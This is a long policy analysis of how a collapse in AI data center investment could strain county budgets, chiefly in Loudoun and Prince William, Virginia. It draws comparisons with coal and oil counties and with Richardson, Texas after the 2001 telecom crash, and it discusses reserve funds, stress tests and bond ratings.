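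The estimated job gain depends on the comparison group. When Bahar and Wright compared counties with and without data centers, they found an employment gain of about 15 percent. Matching counties by job history cut that to about 4 percent. Comparing places that got data centers with places where projects were canceled gave a much smaller job gain. This is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, since a company had wanted to build in both sets of places, but there were only 52 canceled sites, and they may have had weaker power supplies or more local opposition.

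The size of the local economy also affects the result. Yue and Zeng found a 4.1 percent rise in employment in metropolitan counties and almost no rise in less populous ones. According to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a summary of their research, rural sites often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county. Rural unemployment still fell slightly.

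Bahar and Wright's May draft seems to contradict this, with a gain of 5.6 percent in "rural" counties and 3.3 percent in urban ones. But "rural" there means the half of the sample with fewer jobs. A gain of 4,400 jobs, or a little over 4 percent, implies that the median county had about 100,000 private jobs, so many of the "rural" counties could have been suburbs or small cities.

Chance also has a large effect on employment in any single county. Bahar and Wright picked 300 counties without a large data center and gave each a made-up opening date. Six years after that date, 63 percent of them had an employment gap at least as large as the average in the real data center counties. The average across the 90 real counties is more reliable than the gap in any one county, but a county can't tell from its own growth how much came from the data centers.

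A sensible planning estimate for a typical county is a few hundred permanent jobs, and a cautious upper estimate is 4 to 5 percent of private employment. Most of the places now getting data centers are rural, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026), so they are likely to gain few jobs and have few to lose.

Loudoun could be different, because a cluster that large may support many more technicians, contractors and suppliers than a single campus in a farming county does. Bahar and Wright left Northern Virginia out of their May draft because its data center industry was established before 2008. In that draft, counties with four or more large facilities gained 23 percent in information jobs, compared with a statistically uncertain 7 percent in counties with one.

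### Construction work would end first

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centers accounts for 319,000 US jobs above trend, Fortune reported in December 2026. These jobs depend on how much companies are building, so the workers would lose their jobs if construction stopped, while the finished data centers kept running.

Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and has created more than 300 operating jobs, according to an excerpt from Bahar and Wright in *Site Selection* magazine. JLARC's figures for a typical Virginia building imply a much higher ratio, about 30 construction workers for each operating job.

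Alvarez and colleagues found the same pattern across the country. Their estimated effect on construction employment was more than eight times as large up to 2005 as up to 2020. When they compared within states, the effect up to 2020 was close to zero.

In many counties, though, construction has lasted long enough to look permanent. In Bahar and Wright's May draft, construction employment was still 11 percent higher six years after the first large data center opened. About half of the counties had since added more large data centers, and companies often build a campus in phases. The median county gained around 700 construction jobs, compared with 500 in the information sector. Families who moved there for construction work and restaurants that opened to feed the crews would depend on the next phase, much as an oil town depends on continued drilling.

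Construction workers could probably find new work more easily than drilling crews in the western oil counties did, because the crews' specialized skills limited their options. Hicks points out that the same concrete team may pour foundations for houses, utilities and commercial buildings within a few months. But finding work would be harder if companies stopped building data centers everywhere, because hundreds of thousands of people could be looking at once.

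A bust would hurt local governments too. Richland Parish is more like an oil boomtown than Loudoun is, because it gets most of its sales tax from the construction of Meta's campus.

### Where the comparison with coal holds

A data center county would most resemble an oil or coal county in its budget. Suppose companies in Loudoun had been buying the same value of servers every year and then bought none for three years. On the county's depreciation schedule, its equipment tax revenue from data centers would fall by 75 percent. If data center real property supplied about a third of the county's data center revenue and lost 27 percent of its value, as in the estimate for Prince William, total data center revenue would fall by about 59 percent.

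Data centers supply about 40 percent of Loudoun's general fund, so the county would lose about 24 percent of it. The loss would be about 14 percent of the county's whole $5.4 billion budget. The average loss for a coal county that lost all its mining, 20 percent, falls between these two figures. Boone lost 38 percent, but over five years instead of three.

Companies based elsewhere make the decisions in both kinds of county. Coal output fell mainly because natural gas became cheaper, and Boone could do nothing about that. A data center county would have just as little influence over whether AI companies can raise money. Its largest taxpayers could also be the ones it has the most trouble collecting from. The hyperscalers are much richer than the coal companies that went bankrupt, but smaller cloud companies and developers with a single tenant may not be.

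Both kinds of county also tend to use the money as it comes in, as Loudoun and Louisa did when they cut tax rates. A coal county that cuts rates in good years has to raise them again when many residents are out of work. Campbell County's reserves show that a county can prepare for a bust even when one industry supplies most of its tax base.

Governments may then give up more revenue to keep the industry. In 2019, after years of decline in coal, West Virginia cut its severance tax on coal for power plants from 5 percent to 3 percent for two years. It also created a tax credit covering up to 80 percent of a coal company's severance tax. States with empty data centers might do the same, especially since servers are easier to move than a mine.

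### Where the comparison fails

Fewer households would lose their income than in an oil or coal bust. In Bahar and Wright's May draft, the median county with only hyperscale data centers had about 36,400 private jobs before the data centers arrived and gained about 1,640. If all the added jobs disappeared, employment would fall by about 4 percent, compared with the 43 percent drop in Mingo County. On the smaller estimates in the Brookings update, the loss would be hard to see in the county's job figures.

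Few people would have a reason to leave a data center county, because few moved there for the work. Bahar and Wright found that data centers had no measurable effect on population growth, which suggests that residents and commuters took most of the new jobs. In a mining town, people who leave to find work can leave behind houses that nobody will buy, which reduces property tax revenue further. Most homes in Loudoun would still have occupants with jobs, and the county could raise the tax on those homes.

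But a data center county would still have to teach the same number of children with less money, so its residents would face higher taxes or worse services. A mining county loses some pupils along with its revenue, so it can close classrooms.

House prices would probably also fall less. The Brookings update estimates that data centers raise house prices by 2 to 5 percent. If that applied to Loudoun, where the average home is assessed at $735,800, about $14,000 to $35,000 of that value would be at risk. Alvarez and colleagues estimate a larger effect, roughly 8 percent by 2020 for a 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue, but their estimate may include price increases that had other causes in places with many graduates. Prices could fall further if the county had to raise its tax rate, because buyers would pay less for a house with a higher yearly tax bill.

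State governments would be better able to help a data center county. West Virginia's severance tax revenue fell from $483 million in 2011 to $262 million in 2016, at the same time as its coal counties were losing money. Virginia would lose much less in a contraction than its data center counties would, so it could afford emergency aid if the legislature chose to provide it.

Data centers also leave less damage behind, since an empty one is a sound building with a large power connection. Dealing with acidic water from old mines could cost $5 billion to $15 billion in West Virginia alone, and polluted streams make it harder to attract new employers.

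A data center county has nothing like the coal or oil itself. An oil county still has its remaining oil after a bust, and if prices recover or drilling improves, companies have to return there to get it, as they did in several regions with shale. A server keeps almost no taxable value after five years, and when demand for computing returns, a company can install new servers wherever power and land are cheapest.

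The buildings and power lines may still bring companies back. When the US military closes a base, the town often gets runways and buildings it can reuse, and it usually has time to plan. A data center county would also have buildings, but perhaps only a few months' warning. In a national bust, many other counties would be trying to fill theirs too.

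## What did the telecom crash of 2001 do to the places that hosted it?

The last national glut of digital infrastructure came in 2001, when American phone and internet companies had built far more fiber-optic cable than they could use. Much of the industry had its offices in the suburbs of Northern Virginia, home to AOL and WorldCom's internet business, and in Richardson, Texas, a Dallas suburb whose chamber of commerce had trademarked the name "Telecom Corridor". Richardson is the better guide to a bust's effect on a local budget because the city has published its tax figures for every year from 1998 to 2007.

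### How the companies built too much

The telecom boom began in 1997, a year after a federal law opened local phone markets to competition, and the bust began in 2000, according to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003). The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in early 2002 that companies had spent about $90 billion between 1997 and 2001 to lay 39 million miles of optical fiber, the thin glass strands that carry data as light. That total probably counts each strand separately, and one cable could hold more than 400.

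Companies were planning for internet traffic to double every 90 days. It was probably doubling only once a year, according to *Telecom Crisis*, the economist Hal Varian's slides for federal regulators. Over three years, traffic would grow to about 4,000 times its starting level at the forecast rate, but only 8 times at the slower rate.

Digging the trench was the expensive part, so companies added spare strands of fiber while it was open. Varian calculated that 266 strands cost no more to install than 24. New equipment then let each strand carry many signals at once, which made the surplus of capacity even larger.

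Estimates of how much fiber was in use differ because they measure different things. The Dallas Fed cites a Merrill Lynch estimate that less than 3 percent of long-distance capacity was in use in April 2001. Merrill Lynch also put the share of fiber in use worldwide at under 9 percent, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate that companies had lit about 10 percent of the available channels.

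These numbers overstate the waste. Networks need spare capacity for busy hours, and planners generally add more when peak use reaches 70 percent, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that companies did not build too many physical routes. They swapped and leased space on each other's cables, so several companies counted the same route.

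But the fall in prices leaves little doubt that supply had outrun demand. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002, according to Gerena's Richmond Fed article *Beyond the Turmoil*. Companies that had borrowed to build could no longer repay their debts. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002. WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in US history at the time, although accounting fraud contributed to it.

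The telecom industry's capital investment fell by half before business stabilized in 2004, according to Noam (2006). Equipment makers lost their customers, and Nortel, a Canadian company with its US headquarters in Richardson, announced 49,000 job cuts in 2001, more than half its workforce.

### What happened to Richardson's tax base

In 1998 Richardson's ten largest taxpayers were all technology or telecom companies, and they owned 23 percent of the city's taxable property. After the crash, the city's office vacancy rate rose from 9.5 percent in early 2001 to 25.9 percent in late 2003, and the Telecom Corridor lost up to 30,000 jobs, according to Dallas Innovates' *Comeback of the Corridor*. Landlords had to compete with their own tenants, who were subletting space they no longer needed.

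The downturn was at first hard to see in job figures. The Dallas Fed reported that telecom employment in Texas was still growing slightly in the fall of 2001, but by then the vacancy rate in Richardson and neighboring Plano had already risen 9.4 percentage points in a year.

The table shows Richardson's property values and sales tax in millions of dollars, from the city's *Comprehensive Annual Financial Report* for fiscal 2007. The total is smaller than the sum of the three columns before it because it leaves out exempt property.

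| Fiscal year | Industrial property | Commercial property | Homes | Total taxable value | City tax rate per $100 | Sales tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 735 | 4,219 | 3,069 | 7,340 | $0.444 | 25.0 |
| 2002 | 921 | 5,077 | 3,762 | 8,808 | $0.444 | 19.0 |
| 2003 | 482 | 5,225 | 4,040 | 8,815 | $0.478 | 19.3 |
| 2004 | 356 | 4,767 | 4,372 | 8,458 | $0.478 | 20.2 |
| 2005 | 216 | 4,652 | 4,509 | 8,332 | $0.525 | 21.0 |
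| 2007 | 275 | 5,286 | 4,888 | 9,245 | $0.575 | 23.6 |

Sales tax revenue fell first, by 24 percent in two years, and had not recovered by 2007. Total property value did not drop until fiscal 2004, more than three years after the bust began.

Industrial property lost 77 percent of its value between fiscal 2002 and 2005. Texas cities tax business equipment, so machinery probably accounts for part of the loss. Every $100 of value in 2002 fell to $52 after one year, $39 after two and $23 after three. If companies stopped buying servers, the value of those in Prince William would fall at a similar rate, to $62.50, $37.50 and $25. The first-year drop in industrial property may be overstated, because commercial value rose that year and assessors may have reclassified some industrial property as commercial.

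Rising home values offset most of the damage. Homes gained $746 million in value over the three years when industrial property lost $705 million, and total property value fell only 5 percent. Loudoun would need a much larger rise in home values to get the same protection, because data centers supply 45 percent of its local taxes.

### How the city balanced its budget

Richardson raised its property tax rate by 18 percent between fiscal 2002 and 2005. On the 2005 tax base, the increase was worth about $6.8 million a year, slightly more than the $6 million a year the city had lost in sales tax by 2002. The city tax on a $200,000 home rose from $888 to $1,050. In 2007, a year after issuing $55 million of voter-approved bonds, the city raised the rate again, but that increase went entirely to debt payments.

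The city also cut its staff from 1,022 to 951 while its population grew. The parks department lost 19 of its 101 positions, and the police department shrank from 259 employees to 243 in one year. Spending on construction and other long-lived assets fell from $50.3 million in 2002 to $6.3 million in 2005, partly because the city had finished large projects such as a performing arts center.

The city's main reserve, the uncommitted money in its general fund, grew from $11.5 million to $13.1 million over those three years, so higher taxes and spending cuts covered the whole gap.

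Debt made the cuts harder to avoid. The city had more than doubled its borrowing during the boom, from $94 million in 1998 to $200 million in 2002, when debt payments made up 21 percent of its non-construction spending.

### Why Northern Virginia had it easier

Two telecom companies in Fairfax County, next to Loudoun, also went bankrupt, Net2000 in Herndon and Teligent in Vienna. But the local housing market was strong. In May 2002 nearby Alexandria cut its real property tax rate from $1.11 to $1.08 per $100, and the average homeowner's bill still rose by $292 because home values had risen so much. That was the second smallest increase in Northern Virginia, according to the City of Alexandria's *Alexandria City Council Adopts FY 2003 Budget* (2002).

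Alexandria was never a telecom center, so its budget reflects the region's house prices more than the crash. Loudoun probably benefited from those prices too. Marketplace reported that Loudoun's population had nearly doubled in the 1990s, and slides from LoudounPossible show that homes still made up 81 percent of its tax base in 2007.

The slides sum up the industry's history in Loudoun as "Bubble, burst, bubble, burst, boom". During the first burst, homeowners paid most of the county's taxes. By 2024 commercial property had grown to about half of the tax base, so the county could not count on homeowners to pay most of its taxes in the next burst.

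### Does a bust only change who owns the assets?

Some people think a host community has little to fear, because buildings and cables outlast the companies that go bankrupt. The blogger Bill Schmarzo, in *When Is the Ledger Complete?*, expects few data centers to close in a bust, because lenders or investors would take them over cheaply and install new servers. He points out that investors bought fiber for pennies on the dollar after the telecom crash, and that it later carried broadband and streaming video.

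Fiber supports only part of this argument. Cheap capacity helped some companies, such as US LEC of Charlotte, North Carolina, which expanded its network at low cost. But companies never connected much of the cable they laid in the 1990s, and many have since laid new fiber, according to Communications of the ACM. A contributor to an engineers' forum, in the thread *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had heard from colleagues that better fiber had come on the market, so even cable that lasts for decades can become obsolete.

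A change of owner can also cost the local government money, even when the new owner can pay its taxes. In 1998 MCI, which was part of WorldCom during the crash and later became part of Verizon, had $264 million of taxable property and 4,300 workers in Richardson. In 2007 Verizon had $162 million of taxable property there, 39 percent less, and its business division had 2,256 workers.

The same could happen to a data center. An investor who bought a site for a tenth of its cost would have good evidence that the land and the bare building were worth much less than their assessed value.

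Schmarzo still worries that a town could give up 20 years of taxes on a site and own "nothing of what it became". He suggests that towns negotiate the right to take over a failed site at a nominal price, ahead of the lenders. Mount Pleasant had a similar claim through its first mortgage on Foxconn's land. Lenders would probably resist such a term. A county that took over an empty data center in a national bust would also have to find a tenant itself, and it would collect no property tax on the site while it owned it.

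### Which parts of an AI site are like fiber?

At the $1 billion site from the earlier examples, the parts that would last through a bust make up half the cost but only 27 percent of the first year's tax.

| Part of the site | Would it last? | First-year tax |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | $0.85 million |
| Building | Mostly | $1.70 million |
| Power and cooling | The grid connection would, but cooling may need replacing | $1.70 million |
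| Servers | No | $11.25 million |

Cooling systems can become outdated sooner than expected. LoudounPossible's slides list liquid cooling among the coming changes in data center design, and an owner might have to refit an older, air-cooled hall before a new AI tenant could use it.

In a county that does not tax servers, the reuse argument applies to nearly all of the tax revenue. In Loudoun or Prince William, most of the revenue would disappear with the servers and return only when a new tenant bought more, leaving the county short in the meantime. Once refilled, a site could pay more than before, because its new servers would bring in $11.25 million in the first year, compared with $5.4 million for a fleet of mixed ages that had cost the same.

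### How long did refilling take?

Some of Richardson's buildings got new tenants fairly quickly. In 2004 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved into three buildings on Nortel's mostly empty campus, and by 2007 it had 3,000 workers in the city. Then the mortgage market collapsed, and Bank of America bought Countrywide.

Other sites took much longer. In 2009 Digital Realty, a large data center landlord, formed a joint venture to redevelop the 69-acre campus that Collins Radio set up in the 1950s. It completed eight buildings in seven years, and tenants filled the first seven. This is the strongest local example of data centers reusing telecom land. But Dallas Innovates reports that a tax increment district the city created in 2006 was key to the project, so the general fund probably didn't receive part of the new property tax until later.

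In 2013 the City of Richardson was still looking for ways to renew another part of the corridor, according to its *East Arapaho/Collins Enhancement/Redevelopment Study*.

A new building could also stand idle. Texas Instruments finished a chip factory in Richardson in May 2006, with a 75 percent abatement on its real property tax. In its report for fiscal 2007, the city said the company would start production when the market needed more chips.

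The next table applies these waiting times to the $1 billion site. It assumes that the site, with servers of mixed ages, normally pays $9.65 million a year, and that an empty site pays $2.1 million because its land and buildings have lost half their value.

| Years empty | Similar wait in Richardson after 2001 | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Countrywide moves into Nortel's buildings | $23 million |
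| 8 | Digital Realty starts to redevelop the Collins campus | $60 million |
| 12 | The city studies how to renew East Arapaho and Collins | $90 million |

A county has to balance its budget every year, so taxes from a tenant who arrives in year nine cannot pay for teachers in year two. Richardson's empty offices were also easier to fill than an empty data center would be. A mortgage lender could use Nortel's offices, but few businesses outside computing could use a windowless hall full of cooling equipment.

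### Would scarce power bring tenants back sooner?

The strongest objection to this comparison is that fiber was cheap to duplicate and grid connections are not. A company that wants a lot of power today may have to wait years for it, and access to power is the industry's top challenge, according to LoudounPossible's slides. An empty building with a working connection would let a new tenant skip that wait. If one company failed while others were still growing, its site might fill within months.

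In a national bust, though, power might not stay scarce, because utilities would be finishing plants and lines they had started during the boom. More efficient chips could add to the surplus, just as better equipment added to the glut of fiber. If a new chip did the same work with half the electricity, a company could double its computing without a second grid connection.

Location would matter too. The telecom glut was mostly in long-distance lines, and Varian found that fiber within some cities was still in short supply. LoudounPossible's slides describe a similar split in AI, with companies training models on very large campuses wherever they can get power but running the finished models closer to their users. Loudoun, with its dense networks and nearby customers, would therefore probably refill its buildings sooner than a remote place such as Richland Parish, which would need another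 company that wanted a campus on Meta's scale.

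## How can a local government prepare its budget?

Richardson balanced its budget after the telecom crash by raising its tax rate and cutting staff. A county can reduce the need for both if it saves some of its data center revenue during the boom and does not commit the rest to permanent spending. Loudoun, which has the most at stake, has tried several ways of doing this.

### A fund for wrong forecasts

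In 2023 Loudoun's supervisors created a revenue stabilization fund, a reserve for years when data center taxes fall unexpectedly. The fund's target is 10 percent of the property taxes that data centers pay each year on real estate and equipment. The fund held $80 million by fiscal 2025, according to Blue Ridge Leader, and the county administrator proposed adding $47.7 million in fiscal 2026. That would bring it to about $128 million, slightly more than the target at the time.

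Data Center Dynamics reported that, under the rules staff first proposed, the county could draw on the fund when data center taxes fell below its projections, and would then have three years to refill it. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, told Marketplace that the fund is for "blips in the budget" caused by incorrect estimates.

The fund is large enough for that purpose. Loudoun's $60 million shortfall in 2021 would have used less than half of it.

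The fund would work much less well if receipts fell and stayed down. If data center taxes dropped permanently by $300 million a year, the fund would cover $128 million in the first year. The county would then lower its second-year projection to match, so receipts would no longer fall short of the projection, even though the county would still be collecting $300 million a year less than before. Under the proposed rules, it would also have to repay the fund about $43 million a year for three years.

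King George County's *Revenue Stabilization Fund Policy* allows the county to use its fund to prevent sudden tax increases or to soften a drop in revenue, which could include a lasting one. But the rule is broad enough that supervisors can also use the money in an ordinary tight year, which would leave less for a bust.

Prince William's fund is smaller than Loudoun's. Its revenue stabilization reserve held about $35.9 million after fiscal 2025, or 2 percent of revenue, according to a meeting summary on the website Citizen Portal. The county also wants to set aside 10 percent of the equipment tax it collects from data centers, but its fiscal 2025 surplus was too small to set aside the full amount. The reserve would cover 37 percent of the $96 million that Prince William could lose in its first year of lower tax bills.

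### Spending less of the boom

Loudoun's newer strategy is meant to limit how much the county depends on data center taxes. The Loudoun Coalition says the strategy is to slow spending growth, use extra data center taxes instead of new debt, and stop cutting homeowners' taxes at the data centers' expense. Supervisors adopted the fiscal 2027 budget unanimously.

Spending will be the hardest part to change. County departments' spending grew by about 10 percent a year from fiscal 2023 to 2027, up from 8 percent a year over the previous five years. The county now has growth targets that decline over time, apparently to about 5 percent a year. Later boards don't have to keep to these targets, and the coalition expects agreement to become harder as they tighten.

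The county has gone further in using taxes instead of debt to pay for construction. Its construction program for fiscal 2027 to 2032 uses $1.25 billion of local taxes, $347 million more than the program adopted two years earlier, while planned borrowing rises by only $64 million. If the county had instead borrowed that $347 million at 4 percent for 20 years, it would owe about $25 million a year, even when its revenue fell.

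Loudoun also has a rule to spend surpluses only on one-off needs. The fiscal 2024 surplus was nearly $260 million, and almost $100 million of it came from data centers, according to Clifton's *It's not free money*. Forecasters had been cautious because a new state law affected how counties value data centers and because the utility Dominion was short of power capacity. The supervisors put $60 million into reserves and a fund for retirees' benefits, and most of the rest into construction. The next year's surplus was $194 million, and the county put $25 million of it into its general reserve, according to Clifton's *BOS assigns $194M FY25 budget surplus to one-time priorities*.

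The county kept the real property rate at $0.805 per $100 in 2026. The average homeowner's bill still rises by about $141 because home values went up, Blue Ridge Leader reported. The same budget cut the tax on cars, which the coalition says helped win votes for the strategy. That cut permanently reduces revenue, and the county will have to cover the loss if data center taxes fall.

Prince William County did the opposite for fiscal 2027. It cut the real property rate and raised the tax on computers to move more of the burden "off of residents and onto data centers," as the supervisor behind the increase wrote on the Occoquan District website. The average homeowner's bill is $56 lower than the previous year's. This makes the county more dependent on the tax whose revenue would fall fastest in a bust.

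A county can also try to attract other industries. Loudoun has made this a priority, according to NetChoice, a technology lobby group, which quotes county staff warning that companies could choose other places the next time they invest. Even so, data centers' share of Loudoun's taxable business real estate rose from 34 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2023, and the coalition now puts it at 71 percent.

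Loudoun County may need these measures even without a national bust. In September 2026 its supervisors delayed a vote on a proposal that would have stopped 23 data center projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data center projects*).

### A stress test for Loudoun

In 2023 the Loudoun Coalition urged the county to test its budget against a fall in data center taxes. The county can run a simple version of this test using only public figures. Data centers should bring in about $1.3 billion in taxes in fiscal 2027, roughly two-thirds of it ($870 million) from the tax on equipment. If companies had been buying the same value of servers every year and then stopped, Loudoun's depreciation schedule implies that equipment tax revenue would fall 34 percent in the first year of lower bills and be down 59 percent by the second and 75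 percent by the third.

One cent on the real property tax rate should now raise about $19.4 million, up from $17.3 million in fiscal 2026, because the county's taxable real estate has grown by 12 percent. A one-cent increase would add roughly $80 a year to the average homeowner's bill of about $6,420. The table assumes that the county spends the whole $128 million fund in the first year and makes up the rest by raising this rate.

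| Year of lower bills | Equipment tax lost | Left to cover after using the fund | Increase in the real property rate | Added to the average home's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300 million | $172 million | 8.9 cents | $710 |
| Second | $515 million | $515 million | 26.5 cents | $2,120 |
| Third | $650 million | $650 million | 33.5 cents | $2,680 |

The fund would cover about 43 percent of the first year's loss and nothing after that. By the third year, the average homeowner's bill would be about 42 percent higher than it is now, and the county would have reversed 70 percent of the cut it has made to its real property tax rate since fiscal 2012.

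A partial cut in purchases would be much easier to handle. If companies cut their yearly purchases by 40 percent and kept them at that level, the county would lose about $120 million in the first year, slightly less than the fund holds. The loss would grow to about $206 million in the second year, when the fund would be nearly empty.

### What the test leaves out

Cutting construction would help the county more than the fund would. Canceling its locally funded projects, which average $208 million a year, would close the first year's gap without a tax increase. The second year's tax increase would shrink to about 16 cents, or $1,260 for the average homeowner. The county could not cancel everything, though, because leaving a school half built would waste what it had already spent.

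Cautious forecasts would help too. If the county had budgeted $100 million less than it expected to collect, as it effectively did in fiscal 2024, the first $100 million of the loss would only shrink its surplus. The county also has a general reserve and other savings that are not included in the test.

Other omissions make the test too optimistic. It assumes that the value of data center land and buildings stays steady. If their value fell by 27 percent over three years, as in the estimate for Prince William, Loudoun would lose about another $116 million a year, equal to about 6 cents on the real estate tax rate. Data centers also own about a quarter of the county's taxable real estate, so each cent of tax would raise less as their value fell. Companies might also dispute the county's new depreciation schedule.

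The test shows little about how much warning officials would get. Companies in Loudoun had to report their equipment by March 1 this year, according to the tax consultancy DMA, and the county usually adopts its budget in early April. Officials would probably hear about a halt in orders much sooner, but they would have only about a month to use the reported figures before setting the tax rate.

### Could a county live off its savings?

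Some states put part of their taxes on oil, gas or coal into permanent funds. Since the 1970s, Wyoming's constitution has required a share of the state's severance tax on minerals to go into such a fund, and lawmakers can spend only what the investments earn. North Dakota's voters approved a similar fund in 2010. It receives 30 percent of the state's oil and gas taxes, and lawmakers need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to spend any of the principal.

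Such a fund would keep paying a data center county after the industry had gone, but building it would require a lot of saving. Suppose Loudoun put $130 million a year, a tenth of its data center taxes, into one for ten years and earned 4 percent. The fund would reach about $1.56 billion and could then pay out $62 million a year, equal to only about 3 cents on the real property tax rate. Inflation would reduce the value of that payment over time unless the county reinvested some of the earnings.

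By the third year of a freeze, Loudoun could be losing about $767 million a year, including real property tax. Replacing all of that revenue would take a fund of roughly $19 billion, almost 15 times what the county now collects from data centers each year.

The same $1.56 billion would be more useful if the county planned to spend it. Over five years it could supply about $350 million a year, nearly half of the third-year loss. The county could then raise tax rates and shrink its workforce gradually, and might still have some money left if new tenants arrived early. Such a fund, meant for a lasting fall in revenue, would be about 12 times as large as the one Loudoun has for bad forecasts. It would need different rules, which would let the county draw on it when receipts fell below their earlier level and wait until the industry recovered before refilling it.

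A large county fund would be harder to protect than Wyoming's or North Dakota's. A new board of supervisors can usually change the previous board's policy by a simple majority, and supervisors would be tempted to spend a billion-dollar fund in an election year.

### Why the ratings stay high

Rating agencies judge how likely a government is to repay its bonds. Moody's, Fitch and S&P Global all give Loudoun and Prince William their top rating, and so far they have treated data centers mostly as a strength. Prince William County says S&P's reasons for its rating include the county's cautious management and "a growing tax base supported by data centers." *Bond agencies reaffirm Loudoun's triple-A ratings*, an undated Blue Ridge Leader article, reports that the agencies credited Loudoun with a "diverse tax base." That description is hard to reconcile with data centers now supplying 45 percent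 of the county's local taxes.

In August, KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency, gave its top rating to Henrico County, which borders Richmond and has 37 data centers. It praised the county's growing and diverse tax base, its savings and its ability to give taxpayers rebates in some years.

These ratings are reasonable estimates of whether bondholders will be repaid. When a county sells general obligation bonds, it promises to raise property taxes as much as necessary to repay them. Even after the increases in the stress test, Loudoun's tax rate would be about $1.14 per $100, which its residents are wealthy enough to pay. Bondholders would probably receive every payment while the county cut its school budget and residents paid thousands of dollars more.

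A county's credit rating could still limit how it uses its savings. Fitch expects Prince William to keep reserves of at least 10 percent of its spending. The county's stabilization reserve and its uncommitted general fund money came to about $171 million after fiscal 2025, or 9.5 percent of revenue, though Fitch may count other savings as well. If the county covered the whole first-year loss of $96 million from those two sources, they would fall to about 4 percent of revenue. The county might therefore raise taxes or cut spending early to protect its rating, even though it had saved the money for a bad year.

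Investors in city-owned utilities have more reason to worry, because customers' bills repay those bonds. The analyst Lipton (2026) argues in *Unraveling the data center paradigm sharpens public power investment* that data centers will probably shift risk from one group to another. He wants the market to price each utility's contracts according to how well they protect bondholders. If it did, minimum bills and collateral would affect what a city pays to borrow as well as what its customers pay for power.

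### What investors and residents can find out

A county that sells bonds publishes an official statement, a document for investors that normally describes its finances and lists its largest taxpayers. That list can obscure how concentrated the tax base is in data centers. Ten separate landlords may all depend on the same few tenants, and a list based on real estate leaves out the servers, which account for most of the tax that data centers pay.

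US accounting rules require little more of local governments during a boom. Statement 102 of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which took effect for fiscal years starting after June 15, 2024, covers governments that depend heavily on one source of revenue. But a government has to disclose the risk from this dependence only if an event that could cause serious harm has happened, has begun, or will more likely than not begin within a year of the financial statements' publication. A county whose data centers are still growing could reasonably disclose nothing. Morris and colleagues found similar omissions in coal counties' bond documents.

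Prince William's yearly report on data center taxes gives much more detail, showing what the equipment cost, its taxable value and the receipts from each tax. That is enough for an outsider to estimate how quickly the revenue would disappear. For Loudoun, the coalition had to estimate the data centers' real property tax itself. Either county could publish a stress test with its budget at almost no cost, to show residents how much of a tax cut or a new program depends on companies continuing to buy servers.

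### The case against saving more

Saving for a bust takes money from people who live in the county now. If Loudoun set aside $130 million a year, it could not use that money to cut its real property rate by 6.7 cents, which would save the average homeowner about $535 a year. Over ten years without a bust, that homeowner would give up more than $5,000. Some residents would move away before the county spent any of the savings, so they would put up with the noise and construction without getting the full benefit.

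Residents made a similar argument about the fiscal 2024 surplus, asking the county to return the money. Clifton reports that Supervisor Matthew Letourneau replied that a rebate would have to be proportional to the taxes each taxpayer had paid, so most of it would go to data centers. That was an overstatement if the rebate covered the whole surplus, because data centers had produced less than 40 percent of it. His argument is also weaker against cutting the real property tax rate, because homes and other businesses make up about three-quarters of the property that would benefit.

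Henrico's rebates are a compromise that gives taxpayers money back in a good year without promising them anything the next. Louisa County chose a permanent rate cut over a rebate, but it has also saved. One official estimated that the county already had 60 percent of the cost of an elementary school it needs in two years "sitting in the bank," Cville Right Now reported.

Some forms of preparation are worthwhile even without a bust, which is the strongest reply to the critics. When Loudoun pays cash for a building, it avoids interest on debt whatever happens to AI, and residents get the building now. A reserve earns interest, but usually less than a tax cut or a new school is worth to the people who want one. The case for a very large reserve therefore depends on how likely a bust is, and nobody can estimate that well. Paying cash for construction and hiring more slowly would leave Loudoun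 better prepared without relying on such an estimate.
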